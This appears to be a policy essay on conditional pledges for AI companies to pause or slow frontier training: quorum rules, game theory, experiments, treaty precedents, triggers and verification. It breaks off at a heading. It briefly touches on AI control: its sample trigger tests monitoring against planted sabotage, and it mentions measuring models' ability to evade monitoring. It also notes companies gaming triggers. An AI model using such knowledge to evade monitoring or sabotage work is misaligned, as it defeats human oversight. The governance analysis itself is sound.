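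*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring players to reveal their commitment strategies or source code may be impractical. An AI company can easily publish the text of a pledge, but it will be much less willing to reveal how far along its next model is. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information, who can make disclosure conditional too. A company might open its training records only to rivals that open theirs.

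### Conditional offers in the laboratory

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional offers on 195 people, mainly students, at Heidelberg University. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, every player had 10 points to keep or put into a project, and each contribution gave 6 points to everyone in the group. Contributors got back only 6 of their own 10 points, so keeping the points was always better for the individual. But each player got 30 points if all five contributed and only 10 if nobody did.

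In 19 of the 39 groups, players decided whether to contribute. In the other 20, they either stated how many other contributors they required or refused to contribute. A computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions all held and collected their points. If *m*ᵢ is the total number of contributors that player *i* requires, including player *i*, the computer finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* players have *m*ᵢ ≤ *k*. The striking-out rule gives the same answer.

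These are the shares of players who contributed over the last ten rounds:

| What players knew | Conditional offers | Ordinary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's gain from the project | 93% | 60% |
| Only their own gain | 81% | 53% |

In the groups where players knew only their own gain, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and the percentages exclude players who got nothing. When everyone's gain was known, groups with conditional offers contributed about as much as the others in the early rounds and more later. When players knew only their own gain, contributions in the groups with conditional offers fell sharply at the end, partly because some players tried to free-ride on an arrangement that was working and caused it to collapse.

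Reischmann had not expected the conditions to work at once. In a companion paper, *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), universal refusal is an equilibrium, and players move beyond partial cooperation through repeated small changes. Suppose three of five players contribute, each on the condition that at least two others do. They get 18 points each and the two outsiders get 28. An outsider can safely offer to contribute if all four others do, and once both outsiders make that offer, the computer collects from all five and everybody gets 30. But four contributors who each require three others can also be stable. They get 24 each and the holdout gets 34, and if any of the four pulls out, that player falls to 10. A holdout in this game reduces each other player's payoff by 6 points, whereas a single AI company that keeps racing might cause the disaster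 that the rest gave up revenue to prevent.

*The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), the published version of the experiment, reports that all the stable outcomes fitted this theory. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) then let players choose how much to give by making two offers of the form "x units if the group gives y in total". With full information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no player could have done better without another doing worse. But with incomplete information, ordinary voluntary contributions did just as well as conditional ones. This result is less encouraging for AI companies, which can only guess how much a rival fears a disaster or how close it is to its next model.

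The players also had 20 rounds to learn from, their contributions were identical and impossible to misunderstand, and they earned less than €12 on average. AI companies might get only a few large training runs to practise on, and the leader would give up more than the others by pausing. In the laboratory, the computer collected the points automatically, so nobody could offer points and then withhold them, whereas an AI company that signs a pledge still controls its own data centres.

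## How many rivals must sign before the pledge takes effect

A pledge's activation quorum can be a number of signatories, a list of specific companies, a share of some total such as computing power, or a combination of these. The choice determines which companies can block the pledge by refusing to sign, and which can stay out and race while the signatories hold back.

Suppose five companies own all the computing power at the frontier: A has 40% of it, B 25%, C 20%, D 10% and E 5%.

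| Type of quorum | Example | Who has a veto | Who can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Any three companies | Nobody | Any two, even A and B |
| List of names | A, B and C | A, B and C | D and E |
| Share | Companies with 70% of the computing power | A | Companies with up to 30% between them, such as B and E |
| Combination | A and B, plus any one other | A and B | Any two of C, D and E |

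Requiring a minimum number of signers is the simplest rule to check, but it treats all companies alike. If the minimum were three, C, D and E could meet it with only 35% of the computing power, and would then hold back while the two strongest companies raced. Requiring specific companies to sign avoids this, but each of them can demand something in return for its signature.

Under a share rule, a company has a veto if its share is larger than the share that can still be missing. Each refusal reduces the share that can still be missing, which can give more companies a veto. With a 70% rule, 30% can be missing, so only A has a veto at first. If B refuses, only another 5% can be missing, so C and D also gain vetoes.

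Companies' computing power can be added together, but they seldom publish how much they have, and much of it is used to serve customers rather than to train new models. Capability works better as a cutoff than as a total, for example "every company whose best model scores above a certain level", because two mediocre models don't make a good one. For government regulation, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for.

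A quorum can also apply within each company. In May 2026, a proposal posted online for comment asked individual researchers to pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across the frontier companies did the same. A website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies. A minimum for each company would prevent a walkout from crippling one company while its rivals carried on. The provisional list had seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it was unclear whether Western researchers would sign if the Chinese companies were left out.

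### When two out of three are enough

In the earlier three-company example, a quorum of two leaves the two companies that hold back with 2 each, less than the 3 each would get in an all-out race. The third company gets 9 by staying out and would get only 6 by joining, so it has no reason to join. Signers do better than in an all-out race only if the quorum is three.

Suppose one payoff changes, so that when two companies hold back and one races, those two get 4 each instead of 2, perhaps because the racing company is too far behind to take many of their customers. Without a pledge, each company still does best by racing, whatever the others do.

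| Outcome | Each signatory, original payoffs | Each signatory, changed payoff | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of two, two sign | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Quorum of three, all sign | 6 | 6 | – |
| Quorum not met | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A pair of companies can now gain by holding back, and both have a reason to sign, because if either refuses, they are left with 3.

A quorum of three is still better for A if C would sign, but worse if C would not. Suppose B is certain to sign, and let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that C would sign. A quorum of three is then worth 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 3*q*, to A. A quorum of two, which C would ignore, is worth 4, so A should prefer it if *q* is below one in three. With the original payoffs, the smaller quorum was worth only 2, so the larger one was better even if C was almost certain to refuse.

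The change also makes it harder to insist on a quorum of three. If C refuses, A and B can write a new pledge without C and get 4 each instead of 3. C can foresee this, refuse, and wait for its 9. With the original payoffs, C can't expect this, because A and B would rather race than go ahead as a pair. A smaller group that can manage on its own limits the damage if one company refuses, but it also gives each company more reason to refuse.

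### Minimum participation in theory

C would also welcome a quorum of two even if it did not plan to sign, because it gets 9 if A and B form a pair and only 3 if nobody does. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, use the same logic to explain why all countries often agree on a minimum number of members even when some do not plan to join. In their model, countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. The result is a partial coalition held together by the minimum. An AI company's support for a quorum in negotiations is therefore not evidence that it will sign.

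Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how large a group can be if its members could always renegotiate, as A and B did above. In the simplest version, a country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and gives a benefit *d* to every country, including itself. Since *c* is larger than *d*, no country cooperates alone. If *k* countries cooperate, each of them gets

*d·k* − *c*.

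Suppose *k* countries sign, and each makes an effort that costs it *c* and gives every country a benefit of *d*. The signatories gain only if *k* is larger than *c*/*d*. But if one of them stays out, the others must prefer to give up too, or it can benefit from their efforts without contributing. This requires *d*(*k* − 1) to be no larger than *c*. Together, the two conditions set the size of the group at the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. If *c* is 10 and *d* is 4.5, for example, the group has three members.

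For all 200 or so countries to cooperate, *c* has to be at least 199 times *d*. Each country then gains at most *d* from the whole arrangement, the same amount it gets from one other country's efforts. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can include everyone only when the total gain is small. Having few AI companies at the frontier doesn't guarantee that they will all cooperate, because on some problems even three parties are too many.

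Barrett also warns against carelessly applying the theory to companies. Where firms can legally cooperate, they can sign a contract that courts will enforce, so their agreement does not have to be self-enforcing. Where cooperation is illegal, they may be unable to negotiate openly. A court could stop a signatory from cheating, but it could not force other companies to join the contract.

In economics, an assurance contract is a promise to contribute that lapses if too few others contribute. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analyse a version in which neighbours each offer money for a streetlight. They build it if the offers cover the cost, and otherwise everybody gets a refund. Suppose the light costs 90 and is worth 40 to each of three neighbours. If each offers 30, each gains 10. A neighbour who offers 29 instead loses that gain, because the total falls short and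 the light does not get built. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that all the stable outcomes of this game are efficient, provided the players avoid plainly inferior offers and allow for small mistakes by others. Without those assumptions, nobody offering anything can also be a stable outcome.

The proof also assumes everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. If they don't, a neighbour may offer too little and hope the others make up the difference. If the neighbours can build several lights, a single round of offers no longer guarantees an efficient result, and they need several rounds. A fixed three-month delay is like the single streetlight. If companies instead negotiate over how many months to delay, each can reduce its own offer slightly without losing the whole arrangement.

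### Minimum participation in the laboratory

People sometimes reject a quorum that would make them money. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) describes an experiment in which 72 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. Each player had 10 points, which they could keep or contribute. In the simplest version, each contribution gave 4.5 points to all six players. The group first voted on how many members a coalition needed. Each player then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. If enough players joined, the computer collected their contributions.

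In some groups, every contribution helped, so it was best for all six to join. Each then earned 27 points, compared with 10 if no coalition formed. In the other groups, contributions after the third added nothing, so it was best for exactly three to join. Members then earned 13.5 points and outsiders earned 23.5.

| | All six needed for the best result | Only three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a coalition formed | 85% | 47.5% |
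| Rounds in which the best coalition formed | 68% | 23% |
| Points earned, as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When all six contributions were needed, groups that voted for a minimum of six met it 95% of the time. When three were enough, groups voted for a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds and met it in only 28. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for that minimum. These players gave up 3.5 points rather than let others earn 10 more than they did. Some groups voted for a minimum of six even though three contributions would have been wasted, apparently so that nobody could free ride.

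McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. A company has a more practical reason to behave the same way, because an outsider that races can take its customers as well as earn more. A quorum that allows free riders will therefore probably be harder to meet among AI companies than the payoffs suggest. Players in their experiment also could not join and then cheat. McEvoy (2008) found that contributions fell when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Requiring everyone to join raised contributions significantly.

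### Three real thresholds

**The Kyoto Protocol** could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Countries adopted it in December 1997, but it did not take effect until February 2005.

The Kyoto Protocol's required number of countries was easy to reach, because developing countries counted toward it and did not have to cut anything. The required share of emissions was harder. The United States had produced 36.1% of the emissions, which was too little to block the treaty alone, since 45% could be missing. But after it pulled out in 2001, the remaining countries had only 63.9%, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia's 17.4%. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that Russia's emissions in 2005 were already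 28.7% below its limit, so Russia, whose ratification brought the treaty into force, did not have to cut anything either. After the American exit, Canada and Japan also won more generous accounting for their forests and other carbon sinks as a condition of ratifying. Barrett judges that the entry condition did little to change what countries did. The protocol is still legally in force in 2026, but its last set of targets ended in 2020.

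An AI pledge with a similar rule could be signed mostly by companies far from the frontier, and whether it took effect could then depend on a company that was not planning a large training run anyway. To avoid this, its drafters could count only companies that would have to change their plans to comply.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Thirty years later, 35 of them have ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

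The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until every state on a fixed list ratifies it. The list includes all the states whose tests would matter most, and each has a veto. India objected in 1996 to making the treaty's entry into force depend on Indian ratification. The treaty has still been of some use. Its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. AI companies could likewise set up inspections before enough of them had signed for their pledge to take effect.

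The National Popular Vote compact, the American plan in which states pool their electoral votes, takes effect when its members have a majority of those votes, 270 of 538. No single state has a veto, since even California has only 54. Maine brought the total to 209 when it joined in April 2024, and the compact was still short of 270 in 2026. Its members so far are states that usually vote Democratic, so the last votes are the hardest to get.

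States that together hold 270 electoral votes can decide a US presidential election no matter what the other states do. AI companies have no equivalent threshold. Even if companies with 90% of the computing power hold back, one outsider might still build a dangerous model.

A demanding condition can also fail to persuade anyone. Barrett recalls that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on the condition that other wealthy countries adopt it too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered a 15% cut in emissions on similar terms. The others also rejected that, and Europe settled for 8%.

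### Does the pledge need China?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would take perhaps a couple of years. A pledge among only American companies would therefore give away their lead without preventing the danger.

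AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a leader can slow down and use up part of its lead, then speed up again if a rival gets too close. In mid-2026 it estimated that America led China by four to eight months. But it thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy, and the companies would have time to improve their security. Racing to a more powerful model achieves little if China can steal it.

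A three-month delay by American companies would shrink a lead of four to eight months to between one and five months if Chinese developers kept up their current pace and copying made no difference. If Chinese developers instead needed a full year to close the gap, and closed it steadily, the delay would shrink the lead by only a quarter, to between three and six months. American companies could probably withstand one such delay, but they could not withstand several without rebuilding their lead in between.

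The disagreement is partly about how long the restraint should last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, while AI Futures Project thinks American restraint alone can gain about a year at most. A longer delay should therefore require more signatories. A reasonable rule is to require signatures from every developer that could catch up before the delay ends. On the mid-2026 estimates, Chinese companies would need to sign for a two-year delay but not for a three-month one. The companies could put both delays in one pledge, with the short one taking effect if the American developers sign and the longer one if the leading Chinese developers sign too.

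The same rule applies within the United States. AI Futures Project mostly assumes that the government would restrain all American companies at once, but a voluntary pledge could leave some of them out. According to a reply to the researchers' May 2026 proposal, companies such as Meta and xAI were an estimated two to five months behind the leader. If so, a pledge that left them out would let them catch up with the signers well before China did.

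The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for starting a pledge before every rival has signed. It needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and took effect in 1970. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. But the two superpowers had far larger arsenals than either, which gave them a much safer margin than a few months' lead would give an AI company.

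Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, should count if they are close enough to catch up, just as other developers do. They also help others catch up, because a company that could not have trained a near-frontier model can build on one they release, and nobody can recall the model afterward. A developer that was a year behind when the others signed might then be only a few months behind.

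### New companies and expiry dates

A pledge may also need to account for companies that do not yet exist. If the quorum is a fixed list of companies, a newcomer that reaches the frontier is not bound by the pledge, but the signatories still are. When the signatories hold back, this becomes more likely, because the frontier stands still while the newcomer catches up. If the quorum is instead "every company above a certain level of capability", a newcomer can end the pledge for everyone by reaching that level and refusing to sign.

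As a compromise, the signatories could stay bound for, say, 60 days after the newcomer crosses the cutoff, while it decides whether to sign. If it refused, the custodian would recheck each signatory's condition and release those whose conditions no longer held. A refusal could still weaken the pledge, but not immediately, and a signatory willing to continue without the newcomer could say so in advance.

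Older treaties have also given outsiders reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect once 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it, and it banned trade in those chemicals with non-members. According to Barrett, the threat was enough that members never had to carry it out. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 offered a share of the harvest instead. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes how Canada and Japan gave up hunting seals at sea in return for part of the American and Russian harvest, a share the 1957 version set at 15%. AI companies could offer a newcomer a share of their safety research or computing power, which would be less legally risky than refusing to trade with companies that stay out.

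A pledge should probably expire if too few rivals have signed it by a set date. The test ban and the popular vote compact have no such deadline, so supporters can keep collecting signatures for decades. That works for those agreements because a nuclear explosion or an electoral vote will mean much the same in 20 years. But a company's position in AI can change within months. A company that signed while in third place might be leading by the time the last rival signs, and would then lose far more from the promised delay than it had expected.

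A reluctant rival can wait for the deadline to pass, but a short period with easy renewal would limit this problem. For example, each signature might lapse after six months unless the company renewed it, and the companies could use each renewal to update the list of who is at the frontier. The deadline should stop applying once the quorum is met. Otherwise, a company could decline to renew and so escape a restraint already in effect.

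## What event starts and ends the restraint

A mutual conditional pledge can bind its signatories for months before it requires anything of them. For example, three companies might promise to stop all large training runs if any of them builds a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. The pledge is active once all three have signed, but the restraint starts only when the trigger occurs, which might be months later, if at all. A promise to delay the next large training run by three months needs no separate trigger, because the restraint starts as soon as the pledge is active.

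### Writing a trigger as an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, describes them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, the company must delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. In the primer's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company with such a model may deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

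This wording sets both the start and the end of the restraint, since the company can go ahead once the safeguards work. The company can therefore shorten the restraint by doing the safety work, but it could not shorten a fixed three-month delay that way.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Testers can instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the company to have the safeguards as soon as tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

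Companies that disagree about the danger can still agree on a trigger like this. A company that expects no such model for decades would have to do little more than run the tests, while a more worried company gets its rivals' promise to hold back if such a model appears.

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment usually concerns only a company's own models. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett extend the idea to rivals, in five steps:

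1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work. They might hear from the developer directly, from a public announcement or from a third party.
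4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, which carry different legal risks. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds companies to it. In the second, which comes closest to a mutual conditional pledge, companies agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

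The proposal leaves open what counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. The more companies take part, the more often a false alarm will stop them all. Suppose three companies each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing the model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

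It also leaves open which models are "similar" to the one that failed. They could be similar in design, size, training data or computing power. Company B could respond to company A's failure by pointing to whichever of these makes its own model look different.

### Five possible triggers

Every trigger can start the restraint needlessly or fail to start it in time, and a company can influence each of them.

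| Trigger | False alarm | Missed danger | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test for a dangerous capability | The model has memorised similar tasks but can't do new ones | Testers don't get the model's best work out of it | Test an early version, or put little effort into the test |
| Computing threshold | A huge training run produces a harmless model | A small run with better methods produces a dangerous one | Split a run into parts, or move work to a stage that doesn't count |
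| Rate of progress | One unusually good model looks like a trend | Progress is steady but has already reached a dangerous level | Keep the best models internal, or choose when to report scores |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Agents do a lot of work that matters little | A few ideas from AI matter a great deal | Keep a person nominally in charge of every task |
| Serious incident | One company's careless set-up causes harm that would not have happened elsewhere | The first serious incident is itself the catastrophe | Call the incident minor, or stop looking for incidents |

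Tests for dangerous capabilities are the most direct of these triggers, but they are becoming less informative. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that such tests were not on track to fill their role in if-then commitments. METR reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some limit, and the tests that can show this are running out. A pledge therefore has to specify what happens when test results are inconclusive. Nearly every new model could trigger the restraint if a company has to prove its model safe to avoid it, but almost none will if someone has to prove the model dangerous first.

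A rate of progress takes time to measure, because one good model does not establish a trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, but only by looking back over the whole period. By the time a company is sure progress has sped up, it might have trained several more models.

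The share of research done by AI depends heavily on how it is measured. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, so by that measure AI did 76% of the work. But agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A trigger set at "half of all research" could therefore have started the restraint under one measure but not another.

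In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down its training system on 20 July and then restored it with more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some work then resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, so no rival could have known in advance how long the pause would last.

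On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have "critical" cyber abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A pledge that restrains only the model that failed a test may therefore do little to slow a company down. To avoid this, the drafters would have to specify how signatories may use the freed computing power.

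### Why a computing threshold is weak

Computing power is easy to count, and a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it. But better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. Companies that stayed just under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations could still improve their models in two years as much as if they had used 36 times the computing power.

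Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would not have covered them. Drafters could lower the limit every year, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve, and a lower limit would also apply to companies far from the frontier.

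Even an accurate limit on pretraining, the first stage of training, would not cover much of what now improves models. Caputo (2025) made this point in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computing for each answer. Caputo also cited evidence that further pretraining might no longer improve models much. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show otherwise, but a limit on pretraining would still miss the gains made by other methods.

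### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

In late 2026 the two companies published unusually detailed figures on their own progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. The overall figure depends partly on which tasks researchers hand over, so a company could raise or lower it by handing over different ones.

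Four days later came Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposed a single measure for comparing developers. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Its loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

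OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. On average, GPT-3.5 was as unsure as if it were choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

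Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They plotted models by release date and left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so a company under a limit on its rate of progress could look slower by not releasing its best model. The test also used only a small amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the measurement might have produced the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

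Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But each company had tested its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes. Kaplan's main objection was that loss does not capture what happens after pretraining. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests into one number.

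| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

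The AI Futures Project largely shares these worries but still supports a limit on loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a company gaming the limit with a model that never uses the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. They expect auditors to catch such crude tricks, but think it may be unclear whether a new training method counts as cheating. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text to make the companies' figures comparable.

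Anthropic would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures indicate danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder for rivals to check. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, the company let METR publish its main conclusions on risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

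The companies also disagree about when to slow down, as AFP reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). OpenAI's Pachocki wants "common limits" that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His wording does not specify the limits or how much understanding and monitoring would be enough. Anthropic has instead started with a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may grow longer, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

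Anthropic's rule has a clear start and end, but Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier. The wait also ends regardless of what researchers find. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the wait far too short. Even if self-improving AI took six more generations of Claude to become dangerous, as Häggström optimistically assumes, six waits would add only 84 days.

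### A sample trigger

The draft below uses AI's speed-up of research because that is the danger both companies most want to control. The numbers are illustrative.

- **Start:** Every three months, a tester estimates how many times faster each signatory's research is going because of AI. The restraint starts for all signatories if the tester sees at least a 25% chance that the true figure for any of them is 2 or more.
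- **Restraint:** No signatory uses pretraining or reinforcement learning to build a model more capable than its own best one.
- **End:** The restraint ends for everyone when each signatory's monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that the tester has planted.
- **Expiry:** The restraint ends after 90 days even if some signatories still fail that test. It cannot start again until a signatory has trained a better model.

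Anthropic provided a borderline case in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. With a trigger of exactly 2, the restraint would not have started, and the signatories could have spent weeks disputing the 0.03 difference.

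The draft handles this case better. If the tester's errors follow a bell curve, with a central estimate *m* and a standard error *s*, the restraint starts when

*m* + 0.67*s* ≥ 2.

If *s* is 0.3, the restraint starts when the estimate reaches 1.8. An estimate of 1.97 therefore starts it, since the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is then 46%. If a company withholds evidence and *s* rises to 0.6, the restraint starts at 1.6, so the company gains little by withholding it. This rule produces more false alarms, and signatories could still argue over whether the chance was 24% or 26%. But because of the expiry date, a restraint started by mistake lasts at most 90 days.

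At OpenAI's pace since early 2026, pretraining loss falls by about 0.038 in 90 days. The same drop would have taken 21 months at the earlier pace. But signatories might not lose all of that progress, because the draft lets them keep looking for better algorithms, and they could use what they found as soon as the restraint ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict work on algorithms too. They still consider a temporary slowdown worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good.

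## How signatories can check one another

Under the sample pledge above, each signatory promises not to train a more capable model for up to 90 days. Its rivals can't verify this by watching its releases, because a company may train a model for months before releasing it, or use it only internally.

| What a rival would want to know | What it can see from outside |
|---|---|
| Whether a large training run is under way | Satellite images and power use can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers |
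| How large the run is | Very little, though chip purchases set an upper limit |
| How the newest models score on internal tests | Only what the company publishes, often months later |
| How the company uses unreleased models | Almost nothing, unless staff talk |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as one reason for not publishing details of its computing power and training. But estimates of a company's progress can change when they include its internal models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.7 times its earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

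The information rivals need depends on the restraint. To check a promise to delay a training run, they need the information in the first two rows of the table. To check a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, they need the information in the last row, which is the hardest to observe.

Five methods could fill some of these gaps:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What secrets it exposes |
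|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training runs, internal test results and internal use of models | Projects the company hides from them | Potentially almost everything, but only to the evaluators |
| Reports from cloud and chip suppliers | Heavy use of rented chips and large purchases | What the chips are doing, and small runs that use better methods | How much computing power a company has, and when it uses it |
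| Checks built into the hardware | Whether chips are training models or running them | Unregistered chips, and research on better algorithms | Some details of the work, depending on the design |
| Tests of each other's models | The abilities and faults of the models tested | Models the company withholds, and training under way | Weaknesses in the models, and the tester's methods |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Anything that only a few loyal or frightened people know | Whatever the whistleblower chooses to reveal |

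### Embedded evaluators

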